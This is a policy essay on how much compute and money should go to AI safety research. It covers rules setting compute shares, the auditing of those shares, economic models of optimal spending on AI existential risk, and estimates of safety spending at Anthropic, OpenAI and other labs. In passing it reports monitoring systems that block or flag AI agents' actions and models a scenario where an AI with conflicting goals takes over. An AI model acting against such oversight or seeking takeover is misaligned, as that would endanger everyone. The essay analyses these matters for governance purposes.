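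Publication could make the research less useful, though. Companies would hesitate to run safety tests on their latest models if the published code revealed how those models work. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for others. Companies could use these exceptions to hide capability research, so the auditors would still have to use some judgment. The group assumes, when estimating the effects of its 70 and 25 percent minimums, that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute directly on capabilities would.

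Gan's results suggest that this overlap between safety and capabilities research matters more than uncertainty about how well safety research works. Gan compares a regulator who must fix the shares in advance with one who knows how the research will turn out, under thirteen different assumptions. In the ten cases where safety research does not advance capabilities, fixing the shares in advance raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points. In the other three, the increase can reach 5.9 points. When safety research also speeds up development, customers lose less from it than expected, so the informed regulator would have required more. These figures cover only constant shares and the assumptions Gan tried, but they weaken the objection that nobody can set a sensible share before knowing which research will work.

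### Auditing and hidden compute

Companies have to measure the share of compute they use for safety before anyone can enforce a rule about it. According to Gan, Anthropic says it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so a rule would require records that Anthropic may not keep yet.

Dean and Larsen describe what those records could contain. For each research job, the company would log the chips and hours used, the person responsible, the code, the data, and any agents the job started. For inference, it would record the model, the account, the amount of text processed, and whether the results went into training. AI models and staff would then sort the jobs into capability work and other work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them.

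Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that the company had not counted as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 percent of the compute in this category should have been counted as capability research, the sample would include at least one misclassified project about 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent should have been, the chance would fall to about 45 percent, but the company would face a new sample every two weeks. The method still depends on someone recognizing the misclassified project from its description.

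Companies could also move capability work out of the research category. An outside firm could buy inference as an ordinary customer, use it to produce training data, and sell the data back to the AI company. Or the company could train new models on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither, with auditors inside each company and protected whistleblowers to catch violations. Some conversations would still be hard to check, because companies promise certain customers not to keep transcripts.

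Dean and Larsen mention that false reports can originate below a company's leadership, through conspiracies the leaders don't know about or through employees who classify doubtful work in the company's favor without intending to deceive anyone. They propose that companies publish the figures in the safety frameworks that California law already requires, and later in financial reports, where misleading investors carries heavier penalties. Executives who are liable for the figures would have a reason to make sure they are right.

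Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company under a 15 percent cap could use 21 percent for capability research. By Gan's square-root rule, it would advance about 18 percent faster than the cap allowed, which would weaken the cap but not defeat it. The same error would exceed the 5 percent that Gan assumes for safety research, so auditors could verify a large cut in capability research more reliably than a small increase in safety research.

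Rules could instead restrict which models a company may use for research. Under the AI Futures Project's version, companies could use a model to help develop AI only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, so the public might get to use a new model before it could help build the next one. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that verifying such a rule also requires a full account of a company's compute, since the company could break almost any rule of this kind on chips that nobody monitors.

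In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as deployment delays or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows development immediately while a delay has more effect later. Neither measure would set aside compute for safety research, so a regulator who wanted more compute used for that research would still need to require a minimum share.

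### Rivals outside the rule

A rule that applies to every American company removes one reason to neglect safety, since none of them can get ahead of the others by doing so. But the rule doesn't bind companies in China. If they overtook the American ones, the most powerful models would come from developers under no such rule.

How much this matters depends on where the safety compute comes from. In Gan's model, taking it from customers doesn't delay capabilities, so a company could raise its safety share to 14.8 percent without giving up its lead. But the model assumes that a company's supply of compute doesn't depend on its sales, and a real company that sold less to customers might have less money for chips.

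Cutting capability research does use up American companies' lead over China. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the American companies stopped, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the output of American models and using methods that Americans discovered.

Under Gan's equation for capability, cutting the research share from 50 to 5 percent would delay the end of development by about 15 months, which is longer than the one-year American lead. If the safety research advanced capabilities as much as the AI Futures Project assumes, the effective share would be 10 percent and the delay about 10 months. A rule as strict as the group's example would therefore use up most or all of the American lead, and a small change in an uncertain assumption could determine which.

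The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government, so racing ahead might hand China the same capabilities almost immediately. If the companies improved their security during a slowdown, they might end up with a larger effective lead. China might also slow down for its own safety. But the group accepts that rules in one country can probably gain only about a year, while an international agreement could gain several years or even decades.

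### Whether rules would protect incumbents

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation that their smaller competitors can't afford. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that big American AI companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, erode their commercial advantage. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit. A company's motives are a good reason not to let it write the rules, but they don't settle whether the danger is real.

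Requiring equal percentages could protect the leaders even if nobody intended that. If every company could use only 5 percent of its compute for capability research, a leader with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s could still use 85,000 of them, while a newcomer with 100,000 could use 5,000. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Without the rule, the newcomer could put 90,000 into research and hope to catch up by finding better methods. A 70 percent minimum for inference could also force the newcomer to leave chips idle if it had too few customers.

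Regulators could reduce this problem by exempting companies below a certain size or capability. The exemption would have to end before a newcomer's models became as dangerous as the leaders', and the cap would then protect the leaders again. A minimum for safety research alone would hinder newcomers less. At 15 percent, the company with 100,000 H100s would have to devote 15,000 of them to safety research but could use the other 85,000 to compete, and it could build on the safety research that the leaders had to publish.

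A government could also use the rules to favor some companies over others. The AI Futures Project considers this less likely with compute shares than with limits on estimated risk, because the same percentage applies to every company and a false count of compute is easier to expose than a biased judgment of risk. It therefore considers shares safer if the government is incompetent or hostile, though it thinks a limit on risk would work better under a competent, well-meaning government.

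## How much spending on AI risk would be justified

A government needs a number to set a minimum for safety research, and so does anyone who calls current spending too low, to compare it with. The proposal to reserve a third of research budgets rests on its supporters' judgment, and Gan's shares depend on how much service customers should lose. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones starts from what people already pay to stay alive.

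US agencies count about $10 million of benefit for each death a safety rule prevents. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person. That amount spread over two decades is $5,000 a year, or a little over 5 percent of GDP per person. But this is the most people would pay to remove the risk completely, and spending may remove only part of it.

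### Jones's model

Jones assumes that everyone is alike and, at first, that they care only about their own lives. Each person spends a fraction *x* of their income on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. After *T* years, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(*x*), or stops being a threat. With income set to 1, people choose *x* to maximize

*u*(1 − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*))*V*,

where *u* is the utility of consumption and *V* is the discounted value of the life still to come. Spending lowers the risk according to

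δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*⁻ᵃˣ.

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and *a* measures how effective the spending is. People should keep spending until one more dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival that the dollar could buy. This is the first-order condition:

*u*′(1 − *x*) = −δ′(*x*)*V*.

In the base case, the risk is 1 percent and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. The danger arrives after ten years, when a typical 40-year-old has 30 years left to live instead of 40, so Jones reduces the value of a life to $7.5 million. After discounting, *V* is worth about 122 years of consumption. With γ, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value, set at 2, the condition becomes

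1/(1 − *x*)² = 4.2*e*⁻⁶·⁹ˣ.

If nobody has spent anything yet, the right side is 4.2 and the left side is 1, so protection looks like a bargain. The two sides become equal when people spend 15.8 percent of GDP. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from Jones's base case | Best spending, percent of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 | 0.39% |
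| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20 percent of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80 percent of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
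| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

If spending on AI risk becomes more effective, the best budget can rise, but it can also fall because removing most of the risk then takes less money.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that spending could remove from 0 to 100 percent, and the share of this removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99 percent. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. The zeros come from cases where the risk is small or money does little to reduce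 it. In the base case, Jones's equation gives zero if the initial risk is below about 0.24 percent.

### Counting the cost of every year

These budgets are too high for the value of life that Jones starts from, $10 million. Someone who earns $85,000 a year and gives up 15.8 percent of it pays about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over ten years. In return, their risk of death falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000.

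The discrepancy comes from the first-order condition. Jones measures *V* in years of consumption, so giving up part of one's income for ten years should cost ten times as much as giving it up for one year. The equation in the March 2025 draft includes the cost of only one year. If it included all ten, the left side would be 10/(1 − *x*)², and the first dollar of protection would be worth about 42 cents. The best budget would then be zero in the base case and in every other row of the table except the last, where it would fall from 29.5 to 4.9 percent. Most of the simulations would also give zero.

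The next table shows the base case recomputed with both versions of the equation. "Weak spending" means spending a year's GDP removes 10 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent. "Future people" means counting one future generation as large as the present one. Jones values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American, which raises *V* from 122 to about 448 years of consumption.

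| Assumptions | Jones's equation, percent of GDP | With all ten years of cost, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent risk | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 percent risk, future people | 4.9 | 0 |
| 1 percent risk | 15.8 | 0 |
| 1 percent risk, future people | 29.5 | 4.9 |
| 5 percent risk | 32.6 | 8.3 |
| 5 percent risk, weak spending | 33.5 | 0 |
| 5 percent risk, future people | 45.3 | 22.3 |
| 5 percent risk, future people, weak spending | 60.0 | 5.3 |

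If we count all ten years of cost and place no value on future people, spending becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 2.4 percent. The best budget rises quickly above that point, so a fivefold difference in estimated risk can change the recommendation from spending nothing to spending a twelfth of GDP.

A result of zero depends on the shape Jones chose for δ(*x*), so it does not mean that society should spend nothing. In the base case, even $31 trillion, roughly a year of US GDP, removes only a quarter of the risk, and the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the thousandth. But researchers usually try their most promising ideas first, so the first billion probably reduces risk much more than later ones.

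A rule of thumb in the same draft allows for this. Suppose that every 1 percent increase in spending cuts the remaining risk by η percent. The best total to spend per person is then roughly

η × risk × value of a life.

Jones suggests 0.01 as a low value for η. With a 1 percent risk and $10 million a life, justified spending is $1,000 per person. Jones compares this with a single year's consumption and gets 1.8 percent of GDP a year. Spread over ten years instead, it is $100 per person a year, or about $33 billion for the United States, which is 0.1 percent of GDP. If η were 0.1, so that doubling the budget cut the risk by about 7 percent, the budget would be $330 billion a year, or about 1 percent of GDP. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, both annual budgets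 would be about five times as large. The budget depends as much on η, which nobody has measured, as on the probability of catastrophe.

Jones later called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year, or a third of 1 percent of GDP. Over ten years, this would cost each American about $3,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending would have to cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile. The base case gives only about a third of that reduction, but the requirement is not very demanding, since it means removing one thirtieth of a 1 percent risk.

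### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP when people cut back on activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk was worth $30,000 per person, and the lost output was about $3,400 per person. If people gave up the same proportion of the value of avoiding a 1 percent risk from AI, they would pay about $11,000 each, or 1.3 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

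Jones thinks the comparison is imperfect because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to believe 4 percent was the right amount. Jones and two other economists had earlier estimated that society would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44 percent. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones left open whether the country had spent the right amount on Covid-19 and argued only that it's easy to justify spending large sums to prevent deaths.

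People also had a more selfish reason to spend on Covid-19. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that those who stayed home reduced their own risk the most, and that a government could give vaccines to its own citizens first. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone else equally. Chevalier also questions Jones's assumption that people would pay as much to prevent extinction as they would pay in total to prevent each individual death.

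### Counting foreigners and future people

Many governments already spend some of their citizens' income on saving lives abroad. To be consistent, they should also count foreign lives when they decide how much to spend on AI risk, because a lower risk of extinction protects foreigners too. An extension of Jones's model adds foreign aid as a third use of income and uses aid budgets to estimate how much people care about strangers. This raises the rule-of-thumb budget from 1.8 to about 4 percent of GDP. Both percentages would be much smaller if they included the cost of every year.

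The increase from counting foreign lives depends on how many lives the last dollar of aid saves. Suppose 330 million Americans value their own lives at $10 million each. The total would double if they valued the lives of the 7.9 billion people abroad at about $420,000 each. If the last life saved by aid cost $5,000, and Americans valued foreign lives at that amount, the total would rise by only about 1 percent. *AllotNet* (2026) cites figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that its main donors cut aid by 23.1 percent in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, or 0.26 percent of their national income. Much of this money pays for things other than saving lives, so total aid is a poor measure of how much donors value foreign lives.

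Counting future people could raise the justified budget much further, since one extra generation already increases the value at stake by a factor of 3.7 in Jones's base case. Giving equal weight to thousands of generations could justify almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments should not base policy on such an argument, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The recomputed figures support this for AI if the risk is a few percent or the first few billion dollars are very effective, but not in Jones's base case.

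### When a planner would rather not build the AI

Jones assumes that companies will build the AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also ask whether a planner should allow the AI at all. They study transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people can. In their main example, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover. If AI takes over and shares people's goals, consumption grows by 30 percent a year, but if its goals conflict with theirs, everyone dies.

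With a discount rate of 3 percent and γ at 1.5, the planner builds the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain but came later, the planner would build the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the danger kept rising as people grew richer, the planner would never build it.

The planner accepts so little risk because utility has an upper limit when γ is greater than 1. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. In their formula, such people already have more than 99 percent of the utility that unlimited wealth could give them, so they would gain little by taking the risk. The 0.28 percent limit is far less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on this multiple and on γ. If people consumed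 only 100 times the minimum, the planner would accept a risk of up to about 6 percent. If γ were 1, which removes the upper limit on utility, the planner would accept a 45 percent risk at today's consumption.

Better health could also make people more willing to take the risk. In Jones's earlier work, people with a γ of 2 or 3 accept at most about a 2 percent chance of extinction in return for faster growth. If AI also halved death rates, even those with a γ of 3 would accept about a 25 percent chance, because they would otherwise face a high risk of dying from disease. Growiec and Prettner's equations don't include this benefit.

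They also estimate what people would pay for safety if nobody could stop the AI. Even with γ at 1, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because when consumption grows by 30 percent a year, losing seven-eighths of it leaves people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. The result therefore supports a long delay as much as a large research budget. It also doesn't show how much a government should spend, because it compares a dangerous world with a safe one and leaves out the cost of making the world safe.

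### From a share of GDP to a share of compute

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that is enough to rent about 13 million H100s around the clock, more than seven times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

As a rough estimate, a laboratory with ten times as many chips and the same staff would work only 2.8 times as fast, if safety research works like the software research in the research model that Tadepalli uses. The best split of the money would then be 45 percent for compute and 55 percent for staff. Of the smaller budget of $33 billion, about $15 billion would go to compute. That would rent roughly 620,000 H100s, more than a third of the compute OpenAI had.

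Devoting a share of compute to safety also means giving up something different from devoting a share of GDP to it. Jones weighs protection against consumption in general, whereas Gan weighs it against the service that an AI company's customers receive. Jones's model can't show the benefit of slowing development by taking chips from capability research, because the danger in the model arrives after *T* years regardless of how people spend their money.

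A shortage of good researchers may limit spending on AI safety before a shortage of money does. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in the field in 2026. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants and still leave places empty, so the organizers apparently can't find enough people who meet their standards. New researchers also need experienced ones to supervise them, and it takes years to gain that experience.

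Funders also need staff who can decide where money should go, and Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organization, describes a shortage of them in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The organization expects to direct about $1 billion from its main donor to AI work in 2026. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that philanthropists may soon have $370 billion in new assets, enough to spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes, and asks how much of it could be spent well on AI safety.

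Spending too fast could do harm. A commenter on the online post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, which calls for spending to be more than a thousand times higher, worried that $100 billion a year might make things worse. The commenter pointed out that many people in the field already think some of their colleagues' efforts have increased the danger. This is a good reason to expand gradually, but a weaker reason to keep the budget small, since some of the money could train researchers and pay for independent checks on their work.

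The sooner the danger arrives, the less gradual the expansion can be. If it arrives in 30 months instead of ten years, spending $1,000 a person would require $400 a person each year, or about $130 billion a year for the United States. Growing the field that much faster would probably mean each dollar buys less safety. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* weighs diminishing returns against the chance that AGI arrives soon, and concludes that funders should probably spend more now. It also makes sense to train researchers early, because a government that waits for clear evidence of danger can't then hire experienced ones at short notice.

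### Who would pay

Jones calculates how much a representative person should spend but doesn't say who should collect the money or spend it. Chevalier suggests that the natural next step is for each national government to pay in proportion to its GDP. But other countries would benefit from the research whether or not they contributed. If the United States also slowed its own AI development, a poorer country might gain by speeding up, which would add to the danger.

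An AI company has even less reason to pay. If its owners received about 0.03 percent of the benefit, as in the earlier example, a safety project worth $33 billion to Americans would be worth only about $10 million to them.

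## How much is spent on AI safety now

The leading AI companies all fund some safety research, but it is hard to say how much. Anthropic appears to be the only leading developer that has published the share it devotes to safety, and its figure covers a single week. The remaining evidence is indirect and includes total spending on compute, an old pledge by OpenAI, counts of published research and the budgets of outside funders.

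### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026. It published the figure on September 17 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much research AI does and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because outsiders can check it. The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

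The disclosure also contains a figure of about 12 percent, which news outlets have interpreted in different ways. Some took it to mean that safety work made up 12 percent of the compute used in AI-driven research, which would be twice its share of research compute overall. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used 12 percent of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work. This second reading fits better with the company's suggestion that a pacing agreement could limit the share of compute available to AI research agents, since enforcing such a limit would require knowing that share.

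Anthropic's 6 percent is a conservative count. The company counted any project that served both safety and capability entirely as capability research. It also left out its safeguard classifiers, the models that check customers' requests for misuse, which can use a lot of compute. In the hypothetical disclosure that Dean and Larsen use to illustrate their proposal, classifiers take 4 percent of a company's compute, as much as all the research that doesn't advance capabilities.

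Anthropic also monitors its own agents. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same disclosure, the agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and a system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

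One week of data can't show a trend and may not be typical. Suppose a safety team uses 6,000 of the 100,000 chips a company has running research, or 6 percent. If a large training run ends and 30,000 of those 100,000 chips switch to serving customers, the safety share rises to 8.6 percent, even though the team still uses 6,000 chips.

### Whether compute measures effort

Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most capable models, so the 6 percent understates its overall safety effort. This is plausible, because studying how a finished model makes decisions takes far fewer chips than training a new model from scratch. If 25 percent of a company's researchers worked on safety and each used a fifth as much compute as their colleagues, safety would get about 6 percent of the compute.

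But safety researchers choose projects that fit the chips they can get, so teams with small allocations tend to do research that needs little compute. Judging whether 6 percent is enough requires knowing which experiments researchers gave up or never proposed.

The argument also weakens as AI does more of the research. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks and grouped them into categories. One Claude model investigated how much of the work in each category AI did, and another graded the result. If agents also do much of the safety research, a company can expand it by running more agents, without hiring anyone. Compute then becomes a better measure of effort, and the nature of the work becomes a weaker explanation for a small safety share of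 compute.

### From research compute to all compute

The 6 percent is a share of research compute. The proposals that would reserve 25 percent for safety research, and most models of the problem, use a share of all compute, including what serves customers. To convert one into the other, multiply:

safety share of all compute = 0.06 × research share of all compute.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports from the company's securities filing that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. By Gan's reading, at least 73 percent of that, or about $6.5 billion, did not go to serving paying customers. That leaves at most $2.4 billion for serving the customers who brought in $16.3 billion of revenue.

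If all of the $6.5 billion was for research, safety got 0.06 × 0.73, or 4.4 percent of all compute. Since the $6.5 billion also covers free users and internal use, the true share is probably lower.

| Assumed research share of all compute | Where the assumption comes from | Safety share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Gan's starting point | 3.3% |
| 68% | Dean and Larsen's example | 4.1% |
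| 73% | Anthropic's accounts, if free and internal use were zero | 4.4% |
| 100% | The highest possible | 6.0% |

Other uncertainties are about as large. "About 6 percent" could mean anything from 5.5 to 6.5 percent, and that alone widens the range between the first and third rows from 3.3 to 4.4 percent to 3.0 to 4.7 percent. The accounts measure money over six months, whereas the 6 percent covers Anthropic's compute use in one week of the following quarter. Some customers also reach Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon, on chips that probably aren't in Anthropic's total. Epoch AI estimates that including them would have added roughly a quarter to Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, which would lower the original range to 2.6 to 3.5 percent.

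Safety research probably uses 3 to 5 percent of the compute Anthropic pays for. Gan's model assumes 5 percent, the top of that range. At 3 percent, it implies that researchers would need nine months to halve the danger from a given AI model, compared with eight at 5 percent.

Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which includes the week in July. Three to 5 percent of this is about $300 million to $500 million, enough to rent 50,000 to 80,000 H100s around the clock for the quarter at $2.74 an hour each. Anthropic probably got fewer chips for its money, since the quarter included $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices.

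Safety's share doesn't seem to be low for lack of cash. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion on hand, and has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research, which is a strong reason to keep using its chips for capability research.

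A company's compute figures leave out some of what safety costs it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Amodei lists steps he considers commercially costly, including strict filters on biology questions and a delayed release of the Mythos model. Such steps cost a company mainly in lost sales, so it could sacrifice a good deal for safety and still report that only a small share of its compute goes to safety.

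### Total spending and the other developers

Spending on compute is growing so fast that the amount spent on safety can rise even as its share falls. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic had put 20 percent of its compute spending into safety research in 2023, that would have been $87 million, whereas 3 percent at the 2026 rate would be about $1.2 billion a year. Whether such an increase counts as progress depends on how much more dangerous the models have become.

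Anthropic's spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. One percent of the 2026 figure is $500 million.

OpenAI has not said how much it spends on safety research. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, summarizes an Epoch AI analysis that put OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 at about $7 billion, with $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for inference, which serves customers. Research and development took 71 percent, close to the 73 percent that Anthropic's accounts allow. Most of that share probably went to experiments and to models that OpenAI never released.

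If OpenAI, like Anthropic, gave 3 to 5 percent of its compute to safety research, the two companies together would spend $2.7 billion to $4.5 billion a year on that compute. The smaller of the budgets derived from Jones's rule of thumb is $33 billion a year, including about $15 billion for compute, so the two companies would cover about 18 to 30 percent of the compute portion. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its share is close to Anthropic's, and much of what the companies count as safety research may be work that their customers would pay for.

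For Google DeepMind and Meta, even the total is uncertain because both labs belong to parent companies that use many of their chips for other work, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's best guess is that slightly under half of its compute was for DeepMind's models. Meta owned about 2.3 million, which it divided between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. The compute of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is easier to estimate because most of it is in two large data centers in Memphis. Epoch AI puts it at 600,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent one of the two centers to Anthropic.

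None of these three appears to have published a safety share. They have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and how they would respond, and Google DeepMind also reports results from its tests. Those results don't show how many chip-hours the company spent on the tests or on research into making its models safer.

Chinese developers sometimes disclose more about training than American ones do. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. That figure covers only the model's official training, not the earlier research and experiments, and has no separate entry for safety. There is no good basis for estimating what Chinese companies spend on safety research, and assuming zero would be as arbitrary as assuming 6 percent.

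### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the most ambitious public promise of compute for safety. In July 2023, it promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

Less than a year later, in May 2024, both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get compute. Citing people familiar with the team's work, Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. But OpenAI's leaders told US senators that summer that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not only one team, and that OpenAI was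 still keeping it.

A broader definition of safety work makes the pledge much easier to meet, because it could include testing a model before release, training it to refuse dangerous requests and running filters on customers' conversations. OpenAI did not publish figures that would let outsiders check whether it met the pledge under either definition.

OpenAI also pledged only a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, so the pledge became a smaller share of its total compute as the company grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If "secured" meant the chips it had in 2023, the pledge came to at most about 20,000 H100s, or 1.2 percent of its compute at the end of 2025. If it also included contracts for everything that arrived in 2024, the pledge came to 80,000 H100s,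 or 4.7 percent. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise and still devoted no larger a share of its compute to safety than Anthropic did.

This episode is stronger evidence about OpenAI's commitment to safety research than about how much it spent. OpenAI had made an explicit public promise and had a well-known scientist in charge, but it apparently still refused its safety team chips when other teams wanted them. Its compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so rapid growth alone did not free up chips for safety research. A later section covers what OpenAI spends on monitoring its agents, which is a different use of compute.

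### Counting published research

Since companies rarely disclose how they use compute, some people have tried to infer their priorities from what they publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016, the Anthropic ones to 2021 and the DeepMind papers only to 2023. An AI model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded these probabilities to a yes or no on safety and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of its publications about safety had changed.

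The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Finke found the fall surprising, given Anthropic's reputation, and suggested that the reputation came mostly from its work up to 2023. Finke also suggested that Anthropic may have done as much safety research as before while its product teams began to publish more. The companies' ranges of statistical uncertainty also overlap or nearly overlap.

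Commenters on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* found more serious problems. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety results only on a separate alignment blog, which the count had left out. Finke agreed to add it. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show that it neglects the safety of its main models.

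The most important objection to this method is that AI companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. They have good commercial reasons to keep that research secret, and fewer reasons to hide safety research. Suppose a company completes 400 capability projects and 100 safety projects in a year, and publishes 40 of the capability projects and 80 of the safety projects. Two-thirds of its publications are then about safety, although only a fifth of its projects were. If the company later became more secretive about capabilities, the safety share of its publications would rise even if its mix of projects stayed the same.

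Finke replied that successful capability research should at least become public after some delay, but the commenter doubted that it does. The count also gives every publication equal weight, so a short post about a small experiment counts as much as a paper that took months and thousands of chips. The count covers several years and can show which topics a company likes to discuss in public, but it is a much weaker guide to compute than Anthropic's one-week estimate.

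### Philanthropy and company foundations

Outside the companies, philanthropists have long paid for much of the research that no customer would buy. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, expects to direct $1 billion to AI work in 2026, which is what Anthropic spent on compute every nine or ten days in the third quarter. That money also has to cover policy work, training for new researchers and other projects, and most grants go largely to salaries. Even if all of it went to renting H100s at $2.74 an hour each, it would pay for about 42,000 of them for a year, fewer than Anthropic's safety research seems to use.

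Philanthropy still matters because grants can pay for work that a company would rather not do, such as testing its claims or studying whether it should build a model at all. A few researchers working on a neglected problem may also achieve more than the same number added to a large team. But with their current budgets, philanthropists could not make up for low spending on safety compute inside AI companies.

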